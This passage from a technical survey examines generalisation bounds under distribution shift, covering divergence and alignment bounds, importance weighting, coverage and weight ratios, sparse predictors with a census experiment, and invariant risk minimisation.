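Alignment always causes errors when label frequencies differ between the two domains. Suppose 10% of patients in the training hospital have a disease and 50% in the test hospital do. If the feature distributions are identical, any predictor predicts disease for the same share q of patients in both hospitals. Its error is at least |q − 0.1| in the first and |q − 0.5| in the second, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4, and a model with no training error misclassifies at least 40% of the test patients.

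Zhao and colleagues proved a version that also covers imperfect alignment. If the label frequencies are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

training-domain error + test error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)².

Both distances are Jensen-Shannon distances, here with base-2 logarithms so they range from 0 to 1. The proof uses the triangle inequality to go from the true label frequencies in training to the predicted frequencies in training, then to the predicted frequencies at test, then to the true frequencies at test. The second step is at most D_features, since applying the same predictor to both feature distributions cannot increase the distance between them. The first and third steps are each at most the square root of the error in that domain. For the two hospitals, with D_features = 0, the theorem gives only 0.073, much less than the direct argument gives. It gives 0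 in the example on the line, where half the labels are 1 in both domains but the errors add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer digit recognition from one collection of real images to another. In the four pairs they plotted, test accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The collections contain the ten digits in different proportions, so the decline fits the theorem, although increases in λ* from other causes could produce the same curve. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier measurement in which the lowest joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on unaligned features from ResNet-50, a standard image network.

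Alignment can also make test error harder to detect. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, developed a tighter variant of the divergence for a single trained model h. They train a second predictor, the critic, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. If disagreement between h and the true labels increases from training to test inputs by no more than disagreement between h and the critic does, then the critic's increase bounds the growth in the error of h. Fixing h avoids the maximum over all pairs of predictors, which makes HΔH bounds vacuous in most real problems.

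On 11 image datasets, with critics that used only the model's output scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for models trained without a domain-adversarial penalty like DANN's and in 75% of cases for models trained with one. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the drop, because a critic that disagrees with h only on test inputs can serve as a domain classifier, and the penalty removes the features that such a classifier needs. With critics that had access to all the features, the bound held in every case, but the predicted error was about twice as far from the true error.

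### When the test domain is unseen

In domain generalisation the learner has no test inputs, so it aligns the training domains with one another. It can then use the labels from those domains to detect some bad feature maps. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample like the one on the line, with two training domains whose labels become opposite once their features coincide. But every predictor on those features has errors that add up to 1 across the two training domains, so a learner that minimises training error would reject those features. The paper's own bound includes, for each training domain, the error that domain's labelling function would make on the test domain, which can't be estimated without test data.

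Since the training labels are known, a learner can also align each class separately, which avoids the errors that different label frequencies would otherwise force. Shui and colleagues showed that this is still not enough. In their example, the inputs of one training domain run from 0 to 2 and those of another from 3 to 5, and the feature map is

φ(x) = x from 0 to 2, x − 2 from 3 to 4, and 5 − x from just above 4 to 5.

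The predictor outputs +1 when φ(x) is below 1 and −1 when it is above 1. It makes no training errors, and the features of each class have the same distribution in both training domains. But if the input distribution of each class in the test domain is a total variation distance ε from that in the second training domain, the test error can be ε. Shui and colleagues call this over-matching.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly, everything in the second domain moves left by 0.1, and the rule x − 2 continues below 3. A tenth of each class then gets the wrong label, so the error is 10%. A smoother map that uses 5 − x for the whole of the second domain, and the constant 2 between the domains, aligns the training data equally well. It labels all of the −1 class correctly, and its error is 5%. If the inputs move right instead, both maps have an error of 5%.

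### A bound with a smoothness coefficient

The theorem of Shui and colleagues is meant to reward smoother maps. Errors are averages over classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The bound is

test error ≤ mean training-domain error + κ + α · ε.

Here κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the features of the same class in any two training domains, and ε is the distance between the raw inputs of a class in the test domain and in the nearest training domain. If the feature map adds random noise, each input x has a distribution of features. The Dobrushin coefficient α is the largest total variation distance between the feature distributions of any two inputs.

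The proof compares the test domain with the nearest training domain, class by class. The test error exceeds the error on that training domain by at most the total variation distance between their features. Replacing the nearest domain's error with the mean error over all training domains adds at most κ to the bound. The noisy map from inputs to features multiplies total variation distance by at most α, so a distance of ε between the inputs becomes at most αε between the features.

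With a mean training error of 0.05, κ = 0.02 and ε = 0.3, the bound falls from 0.37 at α = 1 to about 0.22 at α = 0.485. This apparently large gain from smoothness has several problems.

An ordinary neural network adds no noise to its features, so each input's feature distribution is concentrated at a single point. If two inputs have different features, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1. So α = 1 for every deterministic map that is not constant, however smooth it is. Shui and colleagues treat such a network as approximately a noisy one with small variance, but small noise lowers α very little. If the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the largest distance between two inputs' average features, α is still above 0.999999.

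For larger noise, they give a formula that links α to the steepness of φ. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each of m features, and average features at most D apart, it states

α ≤ √2 · √(1 − exp(−D²/(8mσ²))).

The factor m in the published formula is a mistake. The formula relies on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For these two Gaussians, the square of that distance is 1 − exp(−D²/(8σ²)), which does not depend on the number of features. When D = σ, the correct formula gives α ≤ 0.485. If some pair of inputs is D apart, the exact value is 0.383, but with 512 features the published formula would put α below 0.023.

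The second figure in the example is also impossible for a two-class problem in which each mistake counts as 1. If α = 0.485, the features of any two inputs overlap heavily, even those of a cat and a dog. Any predictor separating two distributions at total variation distance t has an average error of at least (1 − t)/2, so the training error would be at least 0.26, not 0.05. A training error of 0.05 requires α to be at least 0.9, and α = 0.9 lowers the bound only from 0.37 to 0.34.

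More generally, a training error of e requires α ≥ 1 − 2e. Putting this into the theorem gives a bound of at least

κ + ε + e(1 − 2ε),

which is never below κ + ε as long as ε is at most one half. In the example, no amount of smoothing could bring the bound below 0.32. A deterministic map with no training error already achieves κ + ε.

### The Jacobian penalty in practice

The theorem led Shui and colleagues to a complexity penalty on the Jacobian of φ, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each input coordinate. They blend one input from each training domain using random weights, then penalise the size of the Jacobian at the blended input. This discourages abrupt changes in φ in the regions between domains, such as the jump at 4 in the over-matching example.

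They added the penalty to four methods and averaged accuracy over the choice of held-out domain. Three of the methods were plain training, DANN, and a version of DANN that aligns each class separately:

| Accuracy without → with the Jacobian penalty | Coloured digits | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 50.9% → 54.5% | 77.7% → 79.7% | 54.7% → 55.9% |
| DANN | 51.1% → 55.7% | 79.2% → 81.6% | 56.1% → 58.3% |
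| DANN within each class | 52.2% → 57.7% | 80.3% → 83.3% | 56.3% → 59.1% |

PACS and Office-Home each contain pictures of objects in four styles. Adding the penalty raised average accuracy for every method on every dataset, by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points, and the penalty weights were chosen without using the test domain. Too large a weight lowered accuracy on PACS. On the hardest version of the coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test, the three methods in the table stayed near 30% even with the penalty, below the 50% that guessing would give.

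These gains are evidence that the penalty helps, but they hardly support the theorem. One of the PACS domains consists of photographs and another of sketches, which are easy to tell apart, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. Also, in a noiseless network, dividing every feature by 10 and multiplying the weights that h applies to them by 10 cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing any prediction.

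Even a perfect version of the theorem would contain ε. Because ε compares raw inputs, no choice of φ, h or penalty weight can change it, and Shui and colleagues call it unobservable. If ε is 0.3 at one hospital and 0.6 at another, the bound for the same deterministic model rises from 0.37 to 0.67.

### Wasserstein distance

The total variation distance can be as large for a tiny change in every input as for a complete replacement of the data. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If every feature vector moves by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01, while the total variation distance may be 1.

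Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, use it in a bound for an unseen test domain. Mix the training domains in any proportions. Then

test error ≤ average error over the mixture + L · W(test domain, mixture),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and L limits how much the loss changes per unit of distance between features. Since the proportions are free, the bound can use whichever mixture lies nearest. A hospital that treats both children and adults may be close to a mixture of a children's hospital and one for adults, though far from each. The distance has to take labels into account, because two domains with the same features and opposite labels would otherwise be at distance zero.

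This kind of bound also gives a better argument for smoothness than the Dobrushin coefficient does. If each example keeps its label when its input moves, and φ changes by at most s per unit change in the input, a raw distance of w becomes at most s·w in feature space. The shift term is then at most L·s·w, even for a network with no noise. The bound depends on the product L·s, so dividing the features by 10 no longer helps.

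That product still cannot be arbitrarily small. Suppose a cat photo and a dog photo are a distance r apart, and the model gives each photo a loss of 0 with its own label and 1 with the other label. The loss must change by 1 over a distance of r, so L·s is at least 1/r, and the shift term is at least w/r. The shift term can be small only if the test domain moves typical inputs by much less than the distance between inputs of different classes.

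To make their bound usable in training, Yeom and colleagues replace the Wasserstein distance between each class's features in a held-out domain and in the other domains with an upper bound. This upper bound is the sum of an alignment loss, the spread of the features within the training domains, and the diameter R of the feature space (the largest distance between any two feature vectors). The Wasserstein distance between two distributions in this space cannot exceed R. Their inequality would therefore hold without the alignment loss and the spread, so it is no reason to expect that a lower alignment loss means a smaller distance. The general bound for an unseen domain includes a distance to the test domain with or without this replacement.

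### One irrelevant pixel

Aaronson and colleagues object that these distances can reach their maximum even when generalisation is easy, as with the pixel that changes from red to yellow in the cat and dog photos. Suppose the class H contains a predictor that depends only on this pixel, and another that gives every photo the same label. The two predictors disagree exactly when the pixel is yellow, which has probability 0 in training and 1 at test. Half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 1, so the bound is vacuous even for a predictor that ignores the pixel and makes no mistakes.

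A natural reply is to measure the distance between the domains after applying φ. Suppose half the photos in each domain show cats, and φ(x) = x₁, which records only whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Then the features have the same distribution in both domains, the joint error is zero, and the bound correctly gives a test error of zero.

The distance is also zero for φ(x) = x₁ XOR x₂, where x₂ is the pixel's colour, because that feature is 0 for half the photos in each domain. Yet it gives the wrong label to every test photo. As with the two feature maps on the line, the difference appears only in λ*, which is 0 for x₁ and 1 for the XOR.

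Aaronson and colleagues therefore compare the domains on the raw features that either the learned predictor or the correct one depends on. A predictor that uses only x₁ passes this test, because cats and dogs are equally common in both domains. The XOR predictor fails because it also depends on x₂, and no training photo had a yellow pixel.

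## Second position: the training data cover the features that matter

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients of all ages, 30% of them over 65, and a clinic uses it only for patients over 65. If the older patients have the same distribution in both places, the total variation distance between the two domains is 0.7. A bound that adds this distance to the training error is of little use. But 30% of the training patients are like the clinic's, so a model that made many errors on them would also have a noticeable training error.

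This argument relies on coverage, the condition that whatever is common in the test domain was not too rare in training. Unlike distance, coverage depends on which domain supplies the training data. If the clinic had trained the model and the hospital used it, the distance would still be 0.7, but the training data would include no younger patients.

### Density ratios and importance weighting

The density ratio w(x) is the probability density of input x in the test domain divided by its density in training. In the example, w is 0 for younger patients and 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for older ones. Under covariate shift, a predictor's test error is the training-domain average of its errors, each multiplied by w(x). So if w never exceeds a limit B,

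test error(h) ≤ B · training-domain error(h).

A model with 1% error at the hospital therefore has at most 3.3% error at the clinic.

The test error can reach this limit. In the threshold example of Ben-David and colleagues, the test inputs filled the top tenth of the training range, so B = 10. If the labels in that tenth stayed the same, the model from plain training had 10% error on the training inputs and 100% on the test inputs.

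Importance weighting avoids this by multiplying the loss on each training example by w(x). In that example, it did harm only if the labels in the top tenth changed between the domains, or if training and test inputs alternated along the line. Covariate shift rules out the first case, and coverage rules out the second.

w is usually unknown, but a domain classifier can estimate it. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of inputs from both domains and gives an input an 80% probability of coming from the test domain, the estimated density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

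Even with the correct weights, the weighted error can vary widely from sample to sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove that for a predictor fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ weighted training error + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ)/n),

where E[w²] is the average of w² over the training domain. In the threshold example E[w²] is 10. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added terms come to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the standard bound without shift. The ratio n/E[w²], here 1,000, is roughly the effective sample size. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, mention the common view that importance weighting fails when this number is small.

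Cortes and colleagues give an example where importance weighting fails badly. Training and test inputs are both normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in testing. A training input at 0 gets a weight of 0.1, while one at 4 gets a weight of about 275. Only about half of training samples of 10,000 points contain an input at least that far from 0, although 69% of test inputs are farther away. The few most extreme training points then largely determine which predictor the learner chooses.

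For normal distributions, E[w²] is finite only if the ratio of the training standard deviation to the test one is more than about 0.71. In a two-dimensional experiment, Cortes and colleagues found that weighting worked at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them less extreme but corrects only part of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknown properties of the problem, such as the noise level and the severity of the shift.

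### From a training bound to a test bound

The largest value of w is a harsh measure of coverage, because it becomes infinite if training misses even a tiny region. The weight ratio, which comes from Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation—can quantity compensate for quality?*, ignores events too rare to matter. If we can tolerate a test error of ε, it is

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of P_train(E)/P_test(E) over events E with P_test(E) ≥ ε.

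If w never exceeds B, then ρ(ε) is at least 1/B. Suppose instead that training misses a region containing 2% of test inputs but otherwise matches the test domain. Then no finite B bounds w, but ρ(0.05) is still about 0.61, because an event with a test probability of 5% has at most 2% in the missing region and at least 3% in the region that training covers.

The title of the 2012 paper raises the question of whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace one from the right distribution. It can if ρ(ε) is positive and the labels follow the same function in both domains. If a predictor h has a test error of at least ε, the event "h is wrong" has a test probability of at least ε, so its training probability is at least ρ(ε)·ε. Therefore, any predictor with a training-domain error below ρ(ε)·ε has a test error below ε.

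An in-distribution bound therefore becomes a test bound if we replace its target error ε with ρ(ε)·ε. Aaronson and colleagues apply this to the classical theorem on predictors that make no training errors. If the function class contains the true function f and has VC dimension V, then with probability at least 1 − δ every such predictor has a test error of at most ε, as long as

n ≥ C · V/(ρε) · log(1/(δρε)),

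where ρ stands for ρ(ε) and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For ε = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the training-domain error must be below 0.5%, which takes somewhat more than ten times as much data as without shift.

No amount of data reduces the shift term in the first position's bounds, but here the shift only raises the amount of data needed, unless ρ(ε) is zero. If 20% of test inputs come from a region that never occurs in training, ρ(ε) is zero for every ε up to 0.2, and the theorem cannot guarantee a test error below 0.2.

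### Kernel ridge regression

For some regularised learners, theorists know almost exactly how much data coverage costs. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on a fixed, possibly infinite, list of features that a similarity function, the kernel, defines. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study it under covariate shift with w at most B, assuming that the true function belongs to the class. With D features and label noise of variance σ², they prove that the average squared distance from the true function on test inputs is at most a constant times

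σ² · B · D · log(n)/n.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor and a constant. If B = 10, the learner needs about ten times as much data as without shift. The same is true for a large family of kernels with infinitely many features, although the error then falls more slowly with n.

This result is for the unweighted learner, which doesn't need to know w. For some kernels, though, the best penalty weight depends on B. Importance weighting helped in the threshold example because no threshold could fit all the training labels. But when the class contains the true function, a learner with enough data can fit that function everywhere the training data cover.

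A penalty and a hard limit on the norm are no longer interchangeable under shift. Ma and colleagues construct cases where the true function has norm 1, and compare a penalised learner with a constrained one that minimises training error among functions with norm at most 1. If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), the constrained learner's worst-case error never falls below a fixed constant, while the penalised learner's error falls as n^(−2/9). The penalised learner's solution has a norm well above 1, which the hard limit forbids.

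If w has no upper limit but E[w²] is finite, Ma and colleagues use importance weighting and cap the weights at √(n·E[w²]). The result is similar, with E[w²] in place of B and more logarithmic factors. This can be a large improvement. For test inputs with a normal distribution of variance 1 and training inputs with variance 0.9, w is unbounded but E[w²] is only about 1.006. But the proof requires the kernel's eigenfunctions, the features it implicitly uses, to stay below a common limit, which *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) calls difficult to verify. The proof also assumes that w is known. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes a density ratio that is bounded or known exactly.

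### Why coverage of whole inputs usually fails

When many independent features each shift slightly, their density ratios multiply. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each with a 50% probability of "yes" in training and 55% at test. The density ratio of a single feature is at most 1.1, but for the whole input it can reach 1.1 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 × 10⁴¹. E[w²] is about 21,000, so a sample of 10,000 has an effective size below 1. The weight ratio ρ(0.05) is about 1 in 60,000.

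D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, examine the same problem in causal inference, where the two groups are treated and untreated patients. They show that a fixed limit on the density ratio forces the groups to have nearly the same average features. For p independent features with variance 1, their argument gives

average difference in means ≤ √((B − 1)/p).

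With B = 10 and 10,000 features, the average difference can be at most 0.03 standard deviations.

This bound does not always constrain strongly correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels, but another of their results does. If w always lies between 1/9 and 9, no classifier can tell two equally common groups apart with more than 90% accuracy. So if a classifier can almost always distinguish photographs from sketches, whole images do not have this level of coverage.

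Recording more features can make other assumptions more plausible but coverage worse. In the sepsis example, where the two hospitals had different monitors, adding the type of monitor to the inputs could turn the concept shift into covariate shift. But then no training patient would have the second hospital's monitor, so the training data would not cover that hospital's patients.

Sometimes the density ratio doesn't exist even though training inputs surround the test inputs. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) considers test inputs on a lower-dimensional surface inside the training region, such as the diagonal of a square. The diagonal has zero probability under a uniform distribution on the square, so ρ(ε) is zero. The guarantees for this case assume that the true function is smooth, which lets a learner use training points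 near the diagonal.

D'Amour and colleagues also note that if the outcome depends on the inputs only through some summary of them, overlap on that summary can be enough.

### Sparse predictors

Aaronson and colleagues use the set of relevant features as the summary. A predictor is k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of the p features. Suppose that the true function f is k-sparse, and let V now be the VC dimension of the permitted predictors on any fixed k features. Their theorem requires a sample of size

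n ≥ C · (V + k log p)/ε · log(1/(δε)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse predictor h that makes no training errors has a test error of at most ε on every test domain where the features used by h or f, taken together, have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change in any way.

To prove this, let A be the set of features used by h or f, which has at most 2k members. Whether h is wrong about an input depends only on the features in A. Because these have the same distribution in both domains, h has the same error in both. The classical theorem bounds the error in the training domain for all k-sparse predictors at once, so the learner doesn't have to know which features f uses.

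The term for choosing the features, k log p, grows slowly with p, the number of available features. For linear classifiers on five features, V is 6. Increasing p from 10,000 to a million raises V + k log p from about 52 to 75, so the required sample grows by only 44%.

A second theorem weakens the condition from equality to coverage. If the weight ratio ρ(ε), computed on only the features in A, is at least r, the theorem holds with rε in place of ε in the sample size. In the example with 1,000 yes-or-no features, two 5-sparse functions use at most ten features between them. The density ratio on those ten is at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so r is at least 0.38, compared with a ρ(0.05) of about 1 in 60,000 for whole inputs.

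### Why both sets of features matter

Coverage of the features used by f is not enough, because h might use others, as the XOR predictor did with the changed pixel.

Coverage of the features used by h is not enough either. Suppose half the photos in both domains are of cats. In training every cat is indoors and every dog outdoors, while at test half of each are indoors. Half the photos are then indoors in each domain, so the background has the same distribution in both. A predictor that uses only the background, labelling indoor photos as cats and outdoor photos as dogs, makes no training errors but is wrong on half the test photos.

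The type of animal also has the same distribution in both domains, so checking each feature separately reveals no shift. Only the combinations differ. No training photo shows a cat outdoors or a dog indoors, but half the test photos do, so the weight ratio on the two features together is zero for every ε up to one half.

After training, the user knows which features h uses, but generally not which features f uses. To rely on the theorem, the user must therefore know enough about the application to judge which features could determine the label. The test domains that the theorem covers also depend on the predictor. In this example, the theorem gives a guarantee on the test photos for the predictor that uses only the type of animal, but not for the one that uses the background.

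### Subspaces and learned representations

Because a neural network's first layer usually mixes its inputs, Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorems to functions of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W turns p inputs into k weighted sums. The set A becomes the subspace spanned by the rows of both W matrices, one for h and one for f, and has at most 2k dimensions. If the projections of the inputs onto A have the same distribution in both domains, h has the same error in both. The version with a weight ratio also extends to these functions.

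Learning a subspace needs more data than choosing k separate inputs, because the learner can choose among infinitely many subspaces. Limiting the VC dimension of g does not by itself limit the VC dimension of the composed class. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which g is a single function, a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1, and composing it with every possible direction in two or more dimensions produces a class of infinite VC dimension. If g instead combines a fixed number of polynomial conditions of limited degree, a form that includes ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to p for fixed k. Choosing k separate inputs adds only a term in k log p.

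The result also helps only if the first layer discards some information about the input. If W has as many linearly independent rows as the input has dimensions, A is the whole input space, and the condition again requires the training data to cover whole inputs.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, allow a nonlinear φ. Their method learns φ from labelled training data, estimates the density ratio of φ(x) instead of x, and then fits a weighted predictor on the features. They assume that φ is sufficient, meaning that once φ(x) is known, the rest of x carries no further information about the label. If φ produces m features and all the functions involved have smoothness β, the excess loss is at most of order

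n^(−β/(2β + m)),

up to logarithmic factors, while their bound for weighting on whole inputs has p in place of m. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 2⁷, or 128, times as much data for m = 10, and 2⁵² times as much for p = 100.

Weighting on whole inputs can increase the excess loss even when w is known exactly. In one model, each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in training, and only one feature affects the label. If the density of an irrelevant feature rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over that range in the test domain, the leading term of the excess loss grows by a factor of about 1.08. Fifty such features multiply it by about 55. Weighting on the relevant feature alone avoids this increase.

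But the theorem still assumes that w is bounded above on whole inputs. Without this bound, φ can be sufficient in training and useless at test time. The XOR feature in the pixel example is one such φ, since it determines every training label.

Jiao and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. They compared four combinations of learned features and weighting on six datasets, and weighting on the learned features was the most accurate on all six. On Office-Caltech, a collection of object images from four sources, they also started from a network already trained on a large image collection. Their method then did worse than plain training on three of the four test sources. On the Amazon images, its accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 95.8% for plain training.

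### When no predictor is perfect

The sparse theorems so far require some permitted predictor to label every input correctly. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for arbitrary labels. Let opt be the lowest training-domain error of any k-sparse predictor, and let f* be the k-sparse predictor with the lowest joint error λ*. If the weight ratio on the features used by h or f* is at least r, and the sample is large enough, then with high probability a learner that minimises training error has

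test error(h) ≤ (opt + λ*)/r + ε.

The proof follows that of the HΔH bound, but uses coverage instead of the divergence. Under coverage, the probability that h and f* disagree on a test input is at most ε or 1/r times the probability that they disagree on a training input, whichever is larger.

With opt = 3%, λ* = 5% and ε = 1%, the bound is 9% for r = 1 and 17% for r = 0.5. The required sample size now grows as 1/(rε)² instead of 1/(rε). As in the first position, λ* depends on test labels, so concept shift can make the bound vacuous no matter how good the coverage is.

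### An experiment with census data

Aaronson and colleagues tested whether sparser models perform better under a real shift. They trained a classifier on 2024 US census survey data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it on data from Texas. Keeping only the 30 most common occupations left 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas. The inputs had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task.

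The model was logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Aaronson and colleagues tried 17 penalty weights, each with five random splits of the California data. The table gives average results for some of the weights. Accuracy here is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Columns with nonzero weight | California, held-out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
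| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns a model uses rises from 102 to 702, its accuracy hardly changes in California but falls by 9.5 percentage points in Texas. Testing on held-out data from California does not reveal this drop. Very sparse models do worse in both states, presumably because they leave out useful columns.

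Aaronson and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the two states for each column. The largest distance among the columns in use starts to rise at around 100 columns, roughly where accuracy in Texas peaks. This fits the theory, but they point out that it doesn't test the theorem's condition, which concerns the joint distribution of all the features used by the learned and true functions. They measured columns one at a time, and separate columns can match perfectly even when their combinations don't, as in the indoor cats example. They also don't know which features the true function uses.

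The agnostic bound is also far above the observed error. The best models have error rates of about 12% in California and 13% in Texas. If opt is about 12% and λ* about 24%, the bound is at least 36% even with perfect coverage, and it passes 50% once r falls to 0.7.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the number of columns. Accuracy in Texas falls only 1.4 points between 102 and 604 columns, then 8.1 points over the last 98. The models with the two weakest penalties use almost the same number of columns, about 701 and 702, yet accuracy in Texas drops from 79.0% to 77.3%. An L1 penalty limits the size of the weights as well as their number, and a large weight on a column that shifts harms accuracy more than a small one. The theorem accounts only for the number of features. An experiment that fixed the columns and varied the size of the weights could separate the two effects.

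The count depends on how the data are encoded, as with the recoded pixel. The 711 columns represent 29 survey variables. Occupation alone takes up to 30 columns, one for each occupation, so a model with 102 nonzero columns could still use all 29 variables.

Even with a good encoding, sparsity can't always identify the features that determine the label. If every cat in the training data is indoors and every dog is outdoors, a predictor based on the animal and one based on the background each use one feature and make no training errors. Choosing between them requires knowing that changing the background doesn't change the label.

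## Third position: the label depends on its causes in the same way everywhere

The third position assumes that anything may change in the test domain except how the label depends on its causes. This assumption relies on causal knowledge, such as knowing that a photo's background doesn't determine which animal it shows. Unlike in the first position, the shift in everything else can be arbitrarily large.

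Suppose a disease depends on age and blood pressure, and doctors prescribe a certain drug to most patients who have it. In the training hospital, the prescription may predict the disease better than age and blood pressure. If another hospital prescribes a different drug, a predictor that relies on the prescription fails there, but one that uses only the causes still works.

To state the assumption precisely, let x_C be the features that directly cause the label, and write

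y = f(x_C) + noise,

where the noise is independent of x_C and averages zero. This is the label's structural equation, and every other variable has one of its own. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, as a new prescribing policy does. The assumption is that the test domain results from interventions on equations other than the label's.

### Why predicting from causes is safe

In 2018, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues proved in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that a predictor based on the causes is then worst-case optimal, meaning that no other predictor has a lower error in its own worst test domain. Under squared loss, this predictor, f*, predicts the average label given the causes. For any permitted test domain Q, there is another permitted domain Q′ with the same joint distribution of causes and labels, in which all the other features are pure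 noise. No predictor has a lower error than f* in Q′, because the other features carry no information there. The error of f* is the same in Q′ as in Q, because f* uses only the causes. Any other predictor's worst error is therefore at least the error of f* in Q. Since this holds for every Q, the other predictor's worst error is at least the worst error of f*.

The proof requires that Q′ could occur and that the inputs reveal all the direct causes. It also assumes that f* is known. If the training data include only patients aged 20 to 60, they determine f* for a patient of 90 only if we assume a form for f*, such as a straight line. Otherwise the training data must cover the causes, as in the second position, though they need not cover anything else.

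The error of a worst-case optimal rule can still vary between domains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) lets the amount of noise in the label vary between domains within a finite range. The best rule is then the same everywhere, but its error increases with the noise.

Leaving out the prescription reduces accuracy in domains that resemble the training domains. Anchor regression, a later method from the same literature, guards only against shifts up to a chosen size and loses less accuracy in those domains.

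### Searching for the causes

When the label's causes are unknown, differences between training domains can help to find them. *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) proposes a method called invariant causal prediction. It predicts the label from each subset of the features and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every training domain. The true set of causes should pass this test. The method keeps only the features that appear in every passing subset. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the features it keeps are causes.

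The method may keep very few features, or none, if the training domains are too similar to rule out many subsets. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, it rejected most of the true causes. It also fails if the noise in the label varies between domains, because even the true causes then give prediction errors with different distributions. The method has to test every subset of features, which means about a million tests for 20 features. Images have far too many pixels for this, and individual pixels don't cause the label anyway.

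### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a search over feature maps. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which one predictor is the best possible in every training domain at once. Writing Rₑ for the expected loss in training domain e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(h∘φ) over φ and h,

subject to the condition that, in every training domain e, no other predictor h′ on the same features has a lower loss Rₑ(h′∘φ).

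For squared loss, the condition holds exactly when the average label given φ(x) is the same in every training domain where that value of φ(x) occurs. DANN instead aligns the distribution of φ(x) across domains. Two hospitals with patients of different ages can satisfy the condition with age as a feature, but alignment would remove age because its distribution differs between them.

The problem has two levels, since checking one feature map requires finding the best predictor on it in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. It lets φ output the prediction itself, multiplies that output by a number w, and penalises the model if changing w from 1 would reduce the loss in any domain:

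minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ].

If the derivative is zero in a domain, rescaling the predictions would not improve them there. Computing the derivative takes little more computation than the loss, and IRMv1 uses it in an invariance penalty with weight λ.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works through a two-feature simplification of Colored MNIST, in which the task is to classify red or green handwritten digits as low or high. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The digit feature x₁ differs from the label 25% of the time in every domain. The colour feature x₂ differs from it 10% of the time in one training domain, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

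With unlimited data, plain training produces a predictor whose sign always follows the colour. IRM produces 0.5·x₁, which ignores the colour. The table gives error rates, with the loss (half the squared difference from the label) in brackets.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10% (0.167) | 20% (0.269) | 90% (0.985) |
| IRM | 25% (0.375) | 25% (0.375) | 25% (0.375) |

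The IRM predictor makes fewer errors only if the colour is wrong more than 25% of the time. On the test domain, always predicting 0 has a loss of 0.5, and plain training has almost twice that.

The penalty on the plain predictor is only 0.0036, the sum of the squared derivatives in the two training domains (about −0.042 and 0.042). The plain predictor's total training loss is 0.314 lower than the IRM predictor's, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the IRM predictor only when the weight λ exceeds about 87.

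### A predictor with no penalty that still uses colour

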